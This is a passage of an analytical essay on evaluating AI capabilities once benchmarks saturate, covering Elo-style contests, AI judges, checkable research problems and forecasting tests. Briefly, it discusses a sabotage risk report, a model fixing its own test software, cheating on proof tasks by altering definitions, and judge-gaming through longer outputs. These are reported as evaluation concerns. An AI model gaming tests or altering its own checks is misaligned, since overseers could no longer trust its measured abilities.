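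Even taken at face value, a result of none out of 16 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 17% of all staff holding the opposite view. Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than for any earlier model. As a precaution, it prepared the kind of sabotage risk report that its framework would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

In April, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview under a new version of its framework. The threshold was now the ability to replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically, roughly by compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached this threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It based this conclusion mainly on the experience of its staff, who had used the model extensively in their daily work and found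 that it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic acknowledges that this judgment is qualitative and that its basis is hard to show to others.

Anthropic surveyed 18 staff this time. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of scaffold improvements. These answers are close to the first answers about Opus 4.6, although Anthropic considers Mythos Preview significantly more capable. A survey this small can detect a very large change in what staff believe, but it is too coarse to track the change from one model to the next.

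Anthropic also checked whether its capability trend had sped up, a method it describes as very noisy and backward-looking. If the trend had not sped up, the company could have been fairly sure that AI was not speeding up its research. The trend had sped up, so Anthropic had to judge why, and it attributed the gains to other factors.

In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the research threshold either, because its research abilities were comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5 and it was not close to substituting for the company's researchers. In the post *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi accepts the comparison but complains that the tests of autonomy are fully saturated and that Anthropic is "going on vibes".

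Comparison with an earlier model is reasonable when the two models are similar. But if the judgment about the earlier model was wrong, the error carries over to the new one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that under many frameworks, developers who compare each new model with existing AI may also gradually come to accept risks they would once have considered intolerable. A fixed point of comparison avoids this drift. For example, Anthropic's biology tests for Mythos Preview measured how much the model helps people relative to what they could have achieved with the tools of 2023.

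Outsiders also find it harder to check a staff survey than a test score. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that when thresholds are hard to compare or audit, a company can justify the release it wants while claiming to be as careful as its competitors.

### Doubts that harder tests would not remove

Saturation is only one reason developers find it difficult to rule out danger. Some of Anthropic's biology tests were not saturated. In one, experts with doctorates wrote a detailed laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task with help from Opus 4.6. Their protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures, well above the 1.8 that Anthropic had set as the minimum for a reassuring result. Anthropic was still less sure about the risk than it wanted to be, because it didn't know enough about who might attempt an attack and which abilities they lack.

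Separately, that result is hard to compare with results for earlier models. Experts with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, which seems better, but they had four days for the task and the group with Opus 4.6 had three.

Developers can use the word "saturated" loosely. Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its current cyber tests, with about 100% on Cybench and 66% on CyberGym, though 66% leaves room for improvement. The Cybench score counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 30 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt would therefore score about 96%, and a model with a 50% chance would score nearly 100%. Scoring single attempts would separate the two models much better. But an attacker may need to succeed only once, so the more generous score is a sensible choice for judging danger.

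Writing harder tests solved part of this problem. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it published for the two models. Anthropic also said it was less certain than before because of recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. That uncertainty was about how models behave, so a test that ranks their skills more precisely wouldn't resolve it.

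The following doubts all appear in Anthropic's reports on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but only the first is about saturation:

| Reason for doubt | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are too easy | Mythos Preview passes nearly all the research tasks | Harder tasks |
| The tests may not bring out a model's full ability | A different scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's best result on low-level code | Better tools and more attempts |
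| Nobody knows exactly which abilities are dangerous | Anthropic has limited information about possible attackers | Research on threats |
| The threshold is ambiguous | Staff had different thresholds in mind when they answered the survey | A clearer definition |
| The testing itself may be unreliable | Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that tested it | Independent checks |

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* adds that many thresholds don't specify whether a beginner or an expert is using the system. A developer who tests with beginners may underestimate what an expert attacker could do with the same model, even if the test has no ceiling.

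### Reading the solutions to solved tasks

When two systems solve the same task, the record of how they did it may still show which is more capable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this on past models. The researchers treated a task as saturated if the three best models of one half-year had all solved it. They then had an AI judge compare pairs of solutions to these tasks, using only correct solutions. From its verdicts, they predicted how capable the next half-year's models would be on harder tasks.

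Across 16 models, the squared error of these predictions was about a fifth of that of a simple baseline, which assumed that every new model was only as capable as the average of the earlier ones. This baseline is easy to beat because new models are usually better, and a forecast from the existing trend would have been a harder test.

The method also failed when a new kind of model arrived. Judgments calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. For a safety decision, underestimating capabilities is worse than overestimating them, because the developer would add too few safeguards just when capabilities had jumped.

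Outside evaluators may also lack the models' written reasoning, which companies with closed models do not consistently make available. Without it, the prediction error was three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science.

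## Comparing AI systems with each other

A game between two systems needs no human score for comparison and no list of correct moves, because the rules determine who won. It also gets harder as the systems improve, because each faces stronger opponents.

Comparing AI systems with each other loses its advantage if people decide which system won. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models, lets people vote for the better of two answers, so it has the same limits as any other test with human graders.

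### How results become ratings

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings. If A has the rating R_A and B has the rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Only the difference between the ratings matters:

| A's lead in points | A's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
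| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

The Elo model is the item response model with an opponent in place of a question, and one unit on the logistic scale is about 174 Elo points. A 100-point lead gives the same expected score between two beginners as between two programs far above every human. A gap in Elo ratings therefore has a concrete meaning, unlike a gap in exam percentages.

Ratings change when results differ from what the formula predicts. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), which rates chess-playing language models, adds K(W − N·E) to the old rating after N games, where W is the number of wins, E is the expected score per game, and K is 16. A program rated 200 points above its opponent should score 7.6 out of 10, so if it wins nine games and loses one, its rating rises by about 22 points. Researchers who already have all the results usually fit every rating at once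 with the Bradley-Terry model, choosing the values that make those results most likely.

### Ranking chess programs that beat everyone

Suppose one chess engine is rated 800 Elo points above the world champion and another is rated 846 above. They would average 0.990 and 0.992 points per game against the champion. If there were no draws, each engine would have to play the champion about 12,800 times to show which is stronger, whereas about 220 games between the two engines would be enough.

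The developers of Stockfish 18 report that it leads Stockfish 17 by 46 Elo points under the most favourable test conditions. Stockfish 17 had gained up to 46 points on version 16, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 on version 18. No person could have told these versions apart by playing them. If the three gains can be added together, version 19 would score about 69% against version 16.

Independent testers can also rank engines from different developers. In December, CCRL (2025), a volunteer group that maintains engine rating lists, used 800,876 games of Fischer Random chess to rate 558 programs. In this variant, the pieces start in a shuffled order. Torch v4 led with 4090 points, ahead of Stockfish 17.1 with 4081. Each rating had a 10-point margin of error, so the order of the top two was uncertain. By February, Stockfish 18 was first with 4103 (CCRL, 2026).

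An engine also plays better with more time or a faster computer. The testers therefore adjust the time limits on their main lists to the speed of one processor, as Banks (2026) explains in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*.

### Why strong engines need unbalanced openings

Most games between strong chess engines end in a draw. In a hobby tester's list, *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, the engine Obsidian 16 drew 67% of its 68,778 games. If a stronger engine wins 4% of its games, loses 1% and draws the rest, its expected score is 0.515, which corresponds to a lead of only about 10 Elo points.

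Testers can reduce the number of draws by starting games from openings that favour one side. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours between games. From a balanced position, both games may end in draws. From an unbalanced one, the stronger engine may win with the better side and draw with the worse side, winning the pair 1.5 to 0.5. If the advantage is too large, each engine wins with the better side and the pair is tied. The most informative openings are close to the boundary between a win and a draw, just as the most informative exam questions are those a system has an even chance of answering correctly.

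The choice of openings can change the measured gap in strength between two engines. Stockfish's developers report that version 18 won four times as many game pairs as it lost against version 17. In an amateur competition using what its organiser calls "strong openings", SCCT (2026) found a gap of only three Elo points between the two versions, with 73% of games drawn. Each rating had a margin of error of five points, and the opponents and time limits probably differed too, so openings may explain only part of the discrepancy. Still, forecasters shouldn't treat an Elo point as a fixed unit of ability.

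Two systems that usually draw can still be ranked if they play enough games. RamaChess' match archive *Stockfish 18 vs Leela* lists 262 wins for Stockfish, 100 for Leela and 606 draws. Stockfish's score of 58% corresponds to a lead of about 59 Elo points. That score is nearly nine standard errors above 50%, so chance can't plausibly explain the lead if the games are independent.

Games can't distinguish between two systems that both play perfectly, however much the systems differ in other respects. For example, checkers is a draw with perfect play, and the first player can always win at Four in a Row. This limit comes from the rules of the game, so it may be far above human level.

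### A rating belongs to its pool

The zero point of the ratings is arbitrary, as it is on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so ratings from different pools are comparable only if some players took part in both. The same engine, Stockfish 18, has 4103 points on CCRL's Fischer Random list and 3803 on SCCT's.

Ratings of language models that play chess are also hard to compare across papers. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reviews how earlier papers estimated playing strength and finds that no two used the same tournament setting. They differed in the number of games, the rating system and the reference players. Some tested their models against weakened versions of Stockfish and relied on approximate published ratings for those versions. A difference between ratings from two of these papers may mostly reflect different test conditions.

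Forecasters need old systems to stay in the rating pool. If every system improves equally and the testers remove old ones, the ratings may stay flat while ability rises. But an old version eventually loses every game to the newest systems, and then it no longer helps to compare them. Testers then need a chain of intermediate versions, as in benchmark stitching, and errors can accumulate along the chain.

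### Language models in competition

Contests between language models became much larger between 2025 and 2026. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) entered 20 models from 12 developers in a chess tournament played entirely in text. In *CodeClash* (2025), models write programs that compete for them in games such as poker, over tournaments of 15 rounds. Fewer than one tournament in a thousand ended in a draw, so this format avoids the main difficulty of engine chess, which is frequent draws.

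The largest contest is on Game Arena, a platform of Google DeepMind and Kaggle. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings for 39 models, based on 147,015 matches in ten games. Five are board games with no hidden information, including chess and checkers. The others are poker, a version of the board game Hex with hidden moves, a bargaining game, and two team games in which copies of the same model work together.

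Moving first can be a large advantage. In one version of Hex, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 matches. To offset this advantage, the organisers can repeat a match with the players' positions swapped and the same random starting conditions. They also give each game equal total weight in the overall rating, so that games with more matches don't dominate it.

Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361, Claude Fable 5.2 with 356 and GPT-6 Astra with 313. The lowest-rated model had 78, and with a lead of 346 points, Gemini 4 Carbon would be expected to score 88% against it. Plomecka and colleagues could statistically separate 693 of the 741 possible pairs of models. Google made the top two models and also runs the contest. The rules leave little room for bias in scoring a game, but Google chooses which games to include.

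In the middle of the table, neighbouring models were at most nine points apart. A nine-point lead predicts a score of 51.3%, and distinguishing that from 50% would take about 5,700 direct games without draws. At the contest's average cost of about $10 per match, one such comparison would cost about $56,000. Contests can therefore separate generations of models fairly cheaply, but they may be expensive for a developer evaluating a small change to a training method.

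Choosing matches carefully reduces the number needed to rank models. Game Arena's scheduler calculates the level of confidence about which of two models is stronger at a game, and schedules fewer matches between them once that level exceeds 95%. This saved 61.7% of the matches a fixed schedule would have required, although the method of counting team games somewhat inflates the figure. When Plomecka and colleagues replayed the scheduling method on an earlier chess tournament, it needed 1,462 games instead of 6,120 and produced almost the same ranking.

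A model's rating also depends on which other models are in the pool. GPT-5.5 had 311 points in the first release, which covered 23 models, and 284 in a later release, which covered 39. Between the two releases, the organisers also retested eight of the older models with updated software. A fall in rating under these conditions doesn't mean that the model got worse.

### One number for many skills

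Rating each system with a single number means assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, A will also beat C. Suppose instead that A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. The best-fitting ratings are all equal, so they wrongly predict an even match for every pair. If ten more systems that play like B are added, A rises to the top of the ranking and C falls to the bottom, though neither has changed. A developer who enters many versions of one model can shift the ratings in this way.

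Models with nearly equal overall scores can also have very different strengths. In the first Game Arena release, Claude Opus 5 had 247 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243. Opus 5 beat Sol in every board game of pure calculation except chess, while Sol won at bargaining and took 118 of 200 poker matches. Opus 5 wrote 1.7 to 2.9 times as much reasoning per turn as Sol in the board games, and Sol wrote more than twice as much as Opus 5 in poker and bargaining. Each model tended to win where it reasoned longer, so the results may partly reflect how much computation each one used.

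Training for a single game can produce a high rating without general ability. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes Queen, a language model whose rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds of training on the results of chess searches. Its rating was more than 450 points above that of one general-purpose frontier model and more than 600 above that of another. With only 32 games per model, each rating could easily be off by 100 points, but that is too little to explain the gaps. Queen's higher chess rating does not show that it is better than those models at other subjects, such as chemistry.

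A broad set of games reduces this problem, but people still have to decide what the set should cover. Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 AI researchers to rate how much each game relies on each of six skills, such as planning, spatial reasoning and understanding other players. They used the ratings to build a profile of each model. When they combined the game results in six other ways, at least four of the top five models stayed in the top five. The ranking is therefore fairly robust for these ten games, but this doesn't show that the games represent intellectual work in general.

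Contests can also measure cooperation, which Genewein and colleagues raise as an open question. In Game Arena's team games, partners must help each other to beat the other team. But each model's partner is a copy of itself, so the result may be weak evidence of how well the model works with other systems or with people.

### When AI systems write the tests

In the setter-solver approach, one AI system writes tasks and others try to solve them. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the setter could look for the smallest set of tests that separates other systems as much as possible. It might write a thousand questions, give them to several systems, and keep those that some systems solve and others miss. As the systems improve, the setter can write harder questions much faster than a panel of experts could.

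Keeping only the questions on which two systems' marks differ can raise the share of questions with a wrong answer in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions. One system answers 99% of the other 980 correctly and another answers 97%, and each matches the key on half of the 20 faulty questions. If the two systems' results are independent, their marks will differ on about 39 of the sound questions and 10 of the faulty ones. About a fifth of the new test will then be faulty, compared with 2% of the original.

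Human experts used AI to help find many of the errors in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro. If a superhuman AI system writes questions that no expert can follow, people may be unable to tell a faulty question from one that is just hard. Another AI system could check the answers, but it may make the same mistakes.

A test written by one of the systems being compared may also favour that system. Suppose two systems can each answer 80% of the questions on a subject, and whether one can answer a question is independent of whether the other can. If each writes only questions it can answer, it scores 100% on its own test and 80% on the other's. Each developer could then truthfully report that its system won. If both systems write the same number of questions, neither has this advantage over the other, but a third system trained on the same data as one of them would still benefit.

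*The Token Games* (2026) has language models compete in puzzle duels. It calculates an Elo rating from the duels and separate estimates of each model's ability to write puzzles and to solve them. Separate estimates matter because a model could win by writing puzzles that others find hard, by solving theirs, or both. These estimates alone do not show whether models write puzzles that suit their own strengths.

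Even a test with correct answers and a neutral setter may measure the wrong thing. Questions about obscure footballers could separate two systems very well if only one had been trained on the relevant web pages. A setter told to maximise the differences between systems has no reason to avoid such questions unless someone also specifies which abilities the test should measure.

### Judging between correct solutions

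AI systems can also judge work on existing tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* does this in an experiment on solved tasks, turning an AI judge's preferences into something like an Elo rating.

The judge was one of the three models whose success marked a question as saturated. For up to 100 such questions per subject, spread over a range of difficulty, it compared correct solutions in pairs and had to identify which came from the more capable model. It compared each pair in both orders, because judges may favour the first solution.

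If the judge prefers a new model to an older one in w of n comparisons, the researchers calculate

ℓ = ln((w + 1) / (n − w + 1))

and estimate the new model's ability as

θ_new = θ_old + ℓ/k

where θ_old is the older model's known ability and k measures how sensitive the judge is to differences in ability. They get k from comparisons between older models. Suppose the judge prefers the new model 74 times out of 100, so ℓ is 1.02. If k is 0.8, the new model is about 1.3 units above the older one. The final estimate combines several older models and gives more weight to tests on which the judge has been reliable.

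This table compares the mean squared error of these estimates with that of the baseline, which gives every new model the older ones' average ability, for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026:

| Subject | Baseline | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

The overall error of 0.26 corresponds to a typical miss of about half a unit. In a stricter test that also counted how confident each prediction was, the improvement was significant only in coding and cybersecurity. Solutions in these two areas record many steps and tool uses, which gives a judge more to compare. In coding, judging also beat the baseline for all six closed models the researchers tested, even with the models' reasoning hidden.

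Asking the judge to rate one solution at a time on a scale from 1 to 10 was much less accurate, with an error of 1.01. One physics question shows why. The weaker model, gpt-oss-20b, quoted a standard result, while the stronger one, glm-5.2, derived it in about three times as much text. The judge gave both solutions a 6 when rating them separately, but chose the derivation when comparing them directly, whichever solution came first.

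In the same example, the judge preferred the solution because it included a proof, but missed every time that the proof contained a false statement about a sum of squares. Length and other simple features of the text predicted ability poorly, with an error of 0.86, so the judges must have used more than length. But a developer who trained models to score well with such a judge might get longer derivations without better physics, and none of these results shows how well the method would work after such training.

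The fivefold improvement also depends on a loose definition of saturation, because weaker models could still fail some of the selected questions. When the researchers kept only questions that every older and newer model had solved, the error was about half the baseline's instead of a fifth. In science, the error was slightly higher than the baseline's. The method therefore works less well on completely saturated tests, where developers need it most.

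### Judges weaker than the systems they compare

Many of the new models were stronger than their judges, which came from the previous half-year. Within the 2025 and 2026 groups, the judges' errors did not grow as the gap between the new models and the best older one widened. This suggests that a judge can recognise signs of greater ability in solutions it could not have improved on.

However, the judges always compared a new model with an older one, so the study can rank the new models only indirectly, by how far each one seems to be above the older ones. It doesn't show that a judge can tell which of two much stronger systems did better work. The judges also had an easier task than judges of superhuman work would, because an answer key had already confirmed that both solutions were correct.

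Self-preference seems to have mattered little here, since the results did not change when every case in which a judge assessed its own work was removed. This is somewhat reassuring about AI judges, but a system that writes its own test has more opportunities to favour itself than one that picks between two solutions.

More judgments didn't always reduce the error. For mathematics in early 2026, the error grew with the number of questions judged, which suggests the judge was repeating the same mistake. Combining three judges gave little benefit overall, probably because related models share many biases. Price is a smaller obstacle, since judging one half-year's models in one subject cost $55 to $105.

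Old judges and reference models also became unreliable. In science, the error for early-2026 models was 0.25 with references and judges from the previous half-year and 10.39 with those from 2023. Judges failed much sooner on the first reasoning models. In mathematics, judges from late 2024 had an error of 0.24 for three ordinary models from early 2025 but 6.20 for five reasoning models, which they underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. In the simplest logistic model, where the judges' estimates implied a 50% success rate, the true rate would have been 89% to 95%. Hiding the written reasoning only about halved the error.

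The researchers discovered this failure because they had harder questions with known answers. They had also needed such questions to calibrate the judges on the older models. A developer with only saturated tests could keep using the last calibration, but would have no direct way to tell whether it had stopped working.

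## Tests whose answers need no human to supply them

Some tests don't need known answers, because their answers are much easier to check than to find. A computer can quickly confirm that a ten-day timetable for 500 exams has no clashes, even if nobody has ever found such a timetable before. People still choose the problems, but they can include ones that no person has solved, so human ability doesn't limit the score.

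### Unsolved problems with checkable solutions

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of research problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. A problem qualifies only if a computer can verify a solution. The solution is usually an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find and easy to check.

This format excludes most of mathematics, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, which leaves no object to check. Epoch estimates that 10–40% of the 50 problems in the set have no solution of the required form, so the highest possible score is between 60% and 90%. Epoch also removed two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs would not reliably recognise a correct solution.

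Adamczewski and Bloom's own test instead requires a system to write formal proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks every step. The system may either prove or disprove a conjecture, so a false conjecture is still a solvable task.

The test consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing 1,217 Erdős problems, 652 of them unsolved in August 2026, chose the 68 he considered most interesting and difficult. A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI system gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours.

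A system asked for a proof might try to cheat, for example by changing a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivial. The test therefore runs on two separate machines without internet access. The system works on one and can change anything there, but only the text of its proof reaches the other. A checker called Comparator then confirms that the proof is of exactly the original statement, that it assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and that the kernel accepts the whole proof.

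The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an AI agent resolved nine of 353 formalised Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, those nine statements belong to seven problems, only four of which the agent unambiguously settled. One of the other three used the word "density", which has several meanings in mathematics. The agent settled the problem for two of those meanings and left it open for a third. For the new test, AI wrote the formal statements of 18 conjectures, and Bloom reviewed each one.

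### Why the results are sparse

GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. Astra also disproved a third during the same run, but at a cost of $405, which was over the limit. In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, it resolved five in total:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
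| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ if the set is big enough. A system can therefore score above human level on a test that contains this problem.

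But the test is weak evidence of how the five models compare. A model that resolves none of 68 conjectures could have a true success rate of up to 4.3%, at 95% confidence, which is higher than Astra's score of 3%. Each of the other models also tried problems 74 and 126 only once, and a model with a 50% chance of solving each would fail on both a quarter of the time.

The test gives little information because its problems are so hard, as with an exam on which everyone scores 1%. More attempts would help, but they are expensive. Astra's scored run cost roughly $20,000, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of reaching all five of its solutions at over $220,000. The cost of a solution could in principle be a finer measure than the number of problems solved. But the same model's costs varied almost sixfold on problem 74, so comparing models this way would take more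 than one solution from each.

Nobody knows in advance how difficult an unsolved problem is. In January, The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reported Tao's warning that Erdős problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that many had never received a serious attempt. Bloom's selection accounts for the neglected ones, but he can't tell which famous problem has a short solution. Astra disproved problem 74 every time, once for $47, but it made 172 full attempts at 56 of the problems it never solved.

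Scores may therefore stay flat while ability rises, and then jump. Seven of the 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and one new idea could conceivably settle several of them. Three more give different answers (5, 6 and 7) to the same colouring problem, so a proof of any one resolves all three. A forecaster who saw six conjectures resolved at once could easily mistake one discovery for faster progress overall.

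### What happens once the problems are solved

By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. The count includes every solution by anyone at any cost, so it is not a benchmark score. The pace is still striking, given that The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported in January that AI attempts at Erdős problems succeeded only 1–2% of the time, mostly on easier ones.

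Published solutions can end up in the training data of later models. Epoch's remedy is to drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This is fair to the new model, but every earlier model then scores zero because nobody had solved the remaining problems. The filtered test can therefore show that a new model solves something its predecessors couldn't, but not how far apart the predecessors were. To draw a trend line across several generations, forecasters need the scores from before the solutions appeared.

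Requiring a formal proof also affects the results, because a system may find a correct argument and still run out of budget before writing it in Lean. An OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, in an 18-page proof written in ordinary mathematical language. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised.

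Human referees can check ordinary proofs, but this takes a lot of expert work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, in which 30 experts graded 39 submissions from four AI systems on ten research problems. With two or three referees per submission, that took between 78 and 117 reviews, and the work must be repeated for every new system. This is the milder form of the problem that Genewein and colleagues describe, in which people can check the work but not at the required rate.

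A proof checker can't be used to judge which questions are worth asking either. Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. A system that solved all 68 problems might still be poor at finding the right questions.

### Optimisation without a known best answer

Some optimisation tasks can be scored with a clock, without anyone knowing the best possible solution. In one, Anthropic asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small language model. By the company's figures, the average speed-up they achieved rose from about three times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, or about four doublings in 11 months.

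The speed-up depends on how slow the original code was. If that code had been twice as fast, the same final programs would have scored 1.5 and 26. The later score would still be about 17 times the earlier one, so the ratio between two models' scores is more meaningful than either score alone.

Even open-ended scores have limits, some set by hardware and others by mathematics. For example, any method that sorts 1,000 items by comparing two at a time needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a textbook method from the 1940s, needs at most 8,977. No system could save more than 5% of those, so people had left little room for improvement on this task long before AI systems attempted it.

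For most practical tasks, nobody knows the best possible result. If several new models in a row all make a program about 80 times faster, the models may have stopped improving, or the code may be nearly as fast as the hardware allows. A mathematical proof of the limit would help tell these apart, but such proofs are rare. A developer can reduce the problem by testing models on many different tasks, since models are unlikely to reach the limits of all of them at the same time. This would also reduce the risk of mistaking skill at one kind of programming for general ability.

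### Predicting events that have not happened

Events supply the answers to forecasting questions. A system states the probability that an event will occur by a certain date, and after that date anyone can score the forecast. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

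Human skill doesn't limit the scores a system can reach here, because the score compares each forecast with what happened. But even perfect use of the available evidence doesn't bring the score to zero. If the evidence supports a probability of exactly 50%, the best expected score is 0.25. A system that finds better evidence can do better than that, so nobody knows how low scores could go.

Small differences in skill take many questions to detect. Suppose one system correctly gives 50% for a series of events and another is always five percentage points off. Their expected scores differ by 0.0025, and that gap takes about 1,540 independent questions to reach the conventional significance threshold. If the second system is ten points off, about 380 are enough. Questions about the same election or the same economy are not independent, so a real test would need more.

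Developers also have to wait for the answers to forecasting questions, so a question about 2031 can't help them choose between two versions of a system this month. Questions about next week give quick results, but a system that is good at them may be bad at long-term forecasts. Questions about past events can be scored immediately, but the system may have read the answers during training.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a superhuman system gives a bank a 70% chance of failing and the bank's customers believe it, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The system would then get a good score partly because people trusted it.

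### Finding errors without knowing the answer

Consistency checks can find some bad forecasts immediately. If a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it can't sensibly give the team a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. At least one of these forecasts is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general method. A tester looks for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, even though nobody knows the answers themselves. If the system's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong.

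Researchers tested whether Leela, a self-taught chess engine, rates positions consistently. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Swapping the colours of all the pieces and mirroring the board gives an equivalent position, so the rating should stay the same. Across 400,000 positions, the two ratings differed by more than 0.25 in only 0.01% of cases. Other checks found more failures. In 0.2% of positions, the rating changed by more than 0.25 after Leela's own recommended move. In one game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero after the move it had recommended for Black.

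If a chess engine gives two equivalent positions different ratings, at least one rating must be wrong by at least half the difference, because both positions have the same true value. For example, if the ratings differ by 0.5, at least one is off by 0.25 or more. A chess beginner could find such an error even in an engine that no grandmaster can beat.

Fluri and colleagues also asked two language models of the time to forecast future events, and counted serious violations of four rules:

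| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of a sporting record never get worse over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| The chances of two related events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The stronger model did better on all four, and Leela also became more consistent when it searched further ahead. Consistency therefore carries some information about ability, but the relation is loose. With eight times as much search, Leela's failures fell only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, and Fluri and colleagues found that when engines differ in design, the stronger one isn't necessarily more consistent.

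A system can also be consistent without any skill. One that answers 50% to every question about whether an event will happen satisfies the first, second and fourth rules, even though its answers carry no information about the future. Developers who use consistency as a target may likewise get consistency without skill. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

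Failures also become rarer as systems improve, so testers have to search for them deliberately. An algorithm that looked for troublesome chess positions found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling. The number of failures found therefore depends on how hard the tester looks, and a fair comparison between two systems requires equal search effort. Consistency checks are probably more useful for deciding whether to trust a superhuman system with a decision than for ranking such systems.

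### Log-loss on data from a program

Log-loss on human text becomes a poor guide to ability because the best prediction depends on people's habits and mistakes. Testers can avoid this problem by using data generated by a computer program. Suppose a 200-bit program prints a million zeros and ones. A system that sees no pattern gives each bit a probability of 50%, for a total loss of about 693,000 nats. A system that works out the rule can predict the remaining bits with almost no loss.

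The theory of induction gives an upper limit for an ideal predictor. It considers every program that could have produced the sequence and gives a program of k bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᵏ. The true program has a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰, so the predictor assigns the whole sequence at least that probability. Its total loss is therefore at most

−ln(2⁻²⁰⁰) = 200 · ln 2 ≈ 139 nats

however long the sequence is. Prediction and compression are closely related here, because standard methods can turn a system's predictions into a compressed file whose size in bits is about its total loss divided by ln 2.

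The lowest possible loss on the chemistry forum was 0.61 nats per answer, and a model that knew more chemistry could score worse. On the program's output, the lowest loss per bit is almost zero, and a model can get near it only by finding the rule or something equivalent. Both tests use log-loss, so the forum test's weakness comes from its human text rather than from log-loss. The tester can also keep making the program test harder by using longer programs, and needs no expert to supply the answers.

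But difficulty does not always rise smoothly. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key is a short program, but nobody knows a practical way to predict its output. Every system would have a loss of 0.69 nats per bit on it, so the test would not distinguish between them. A useful test needs sequences whose rules only some systems can find.

### SuperARC

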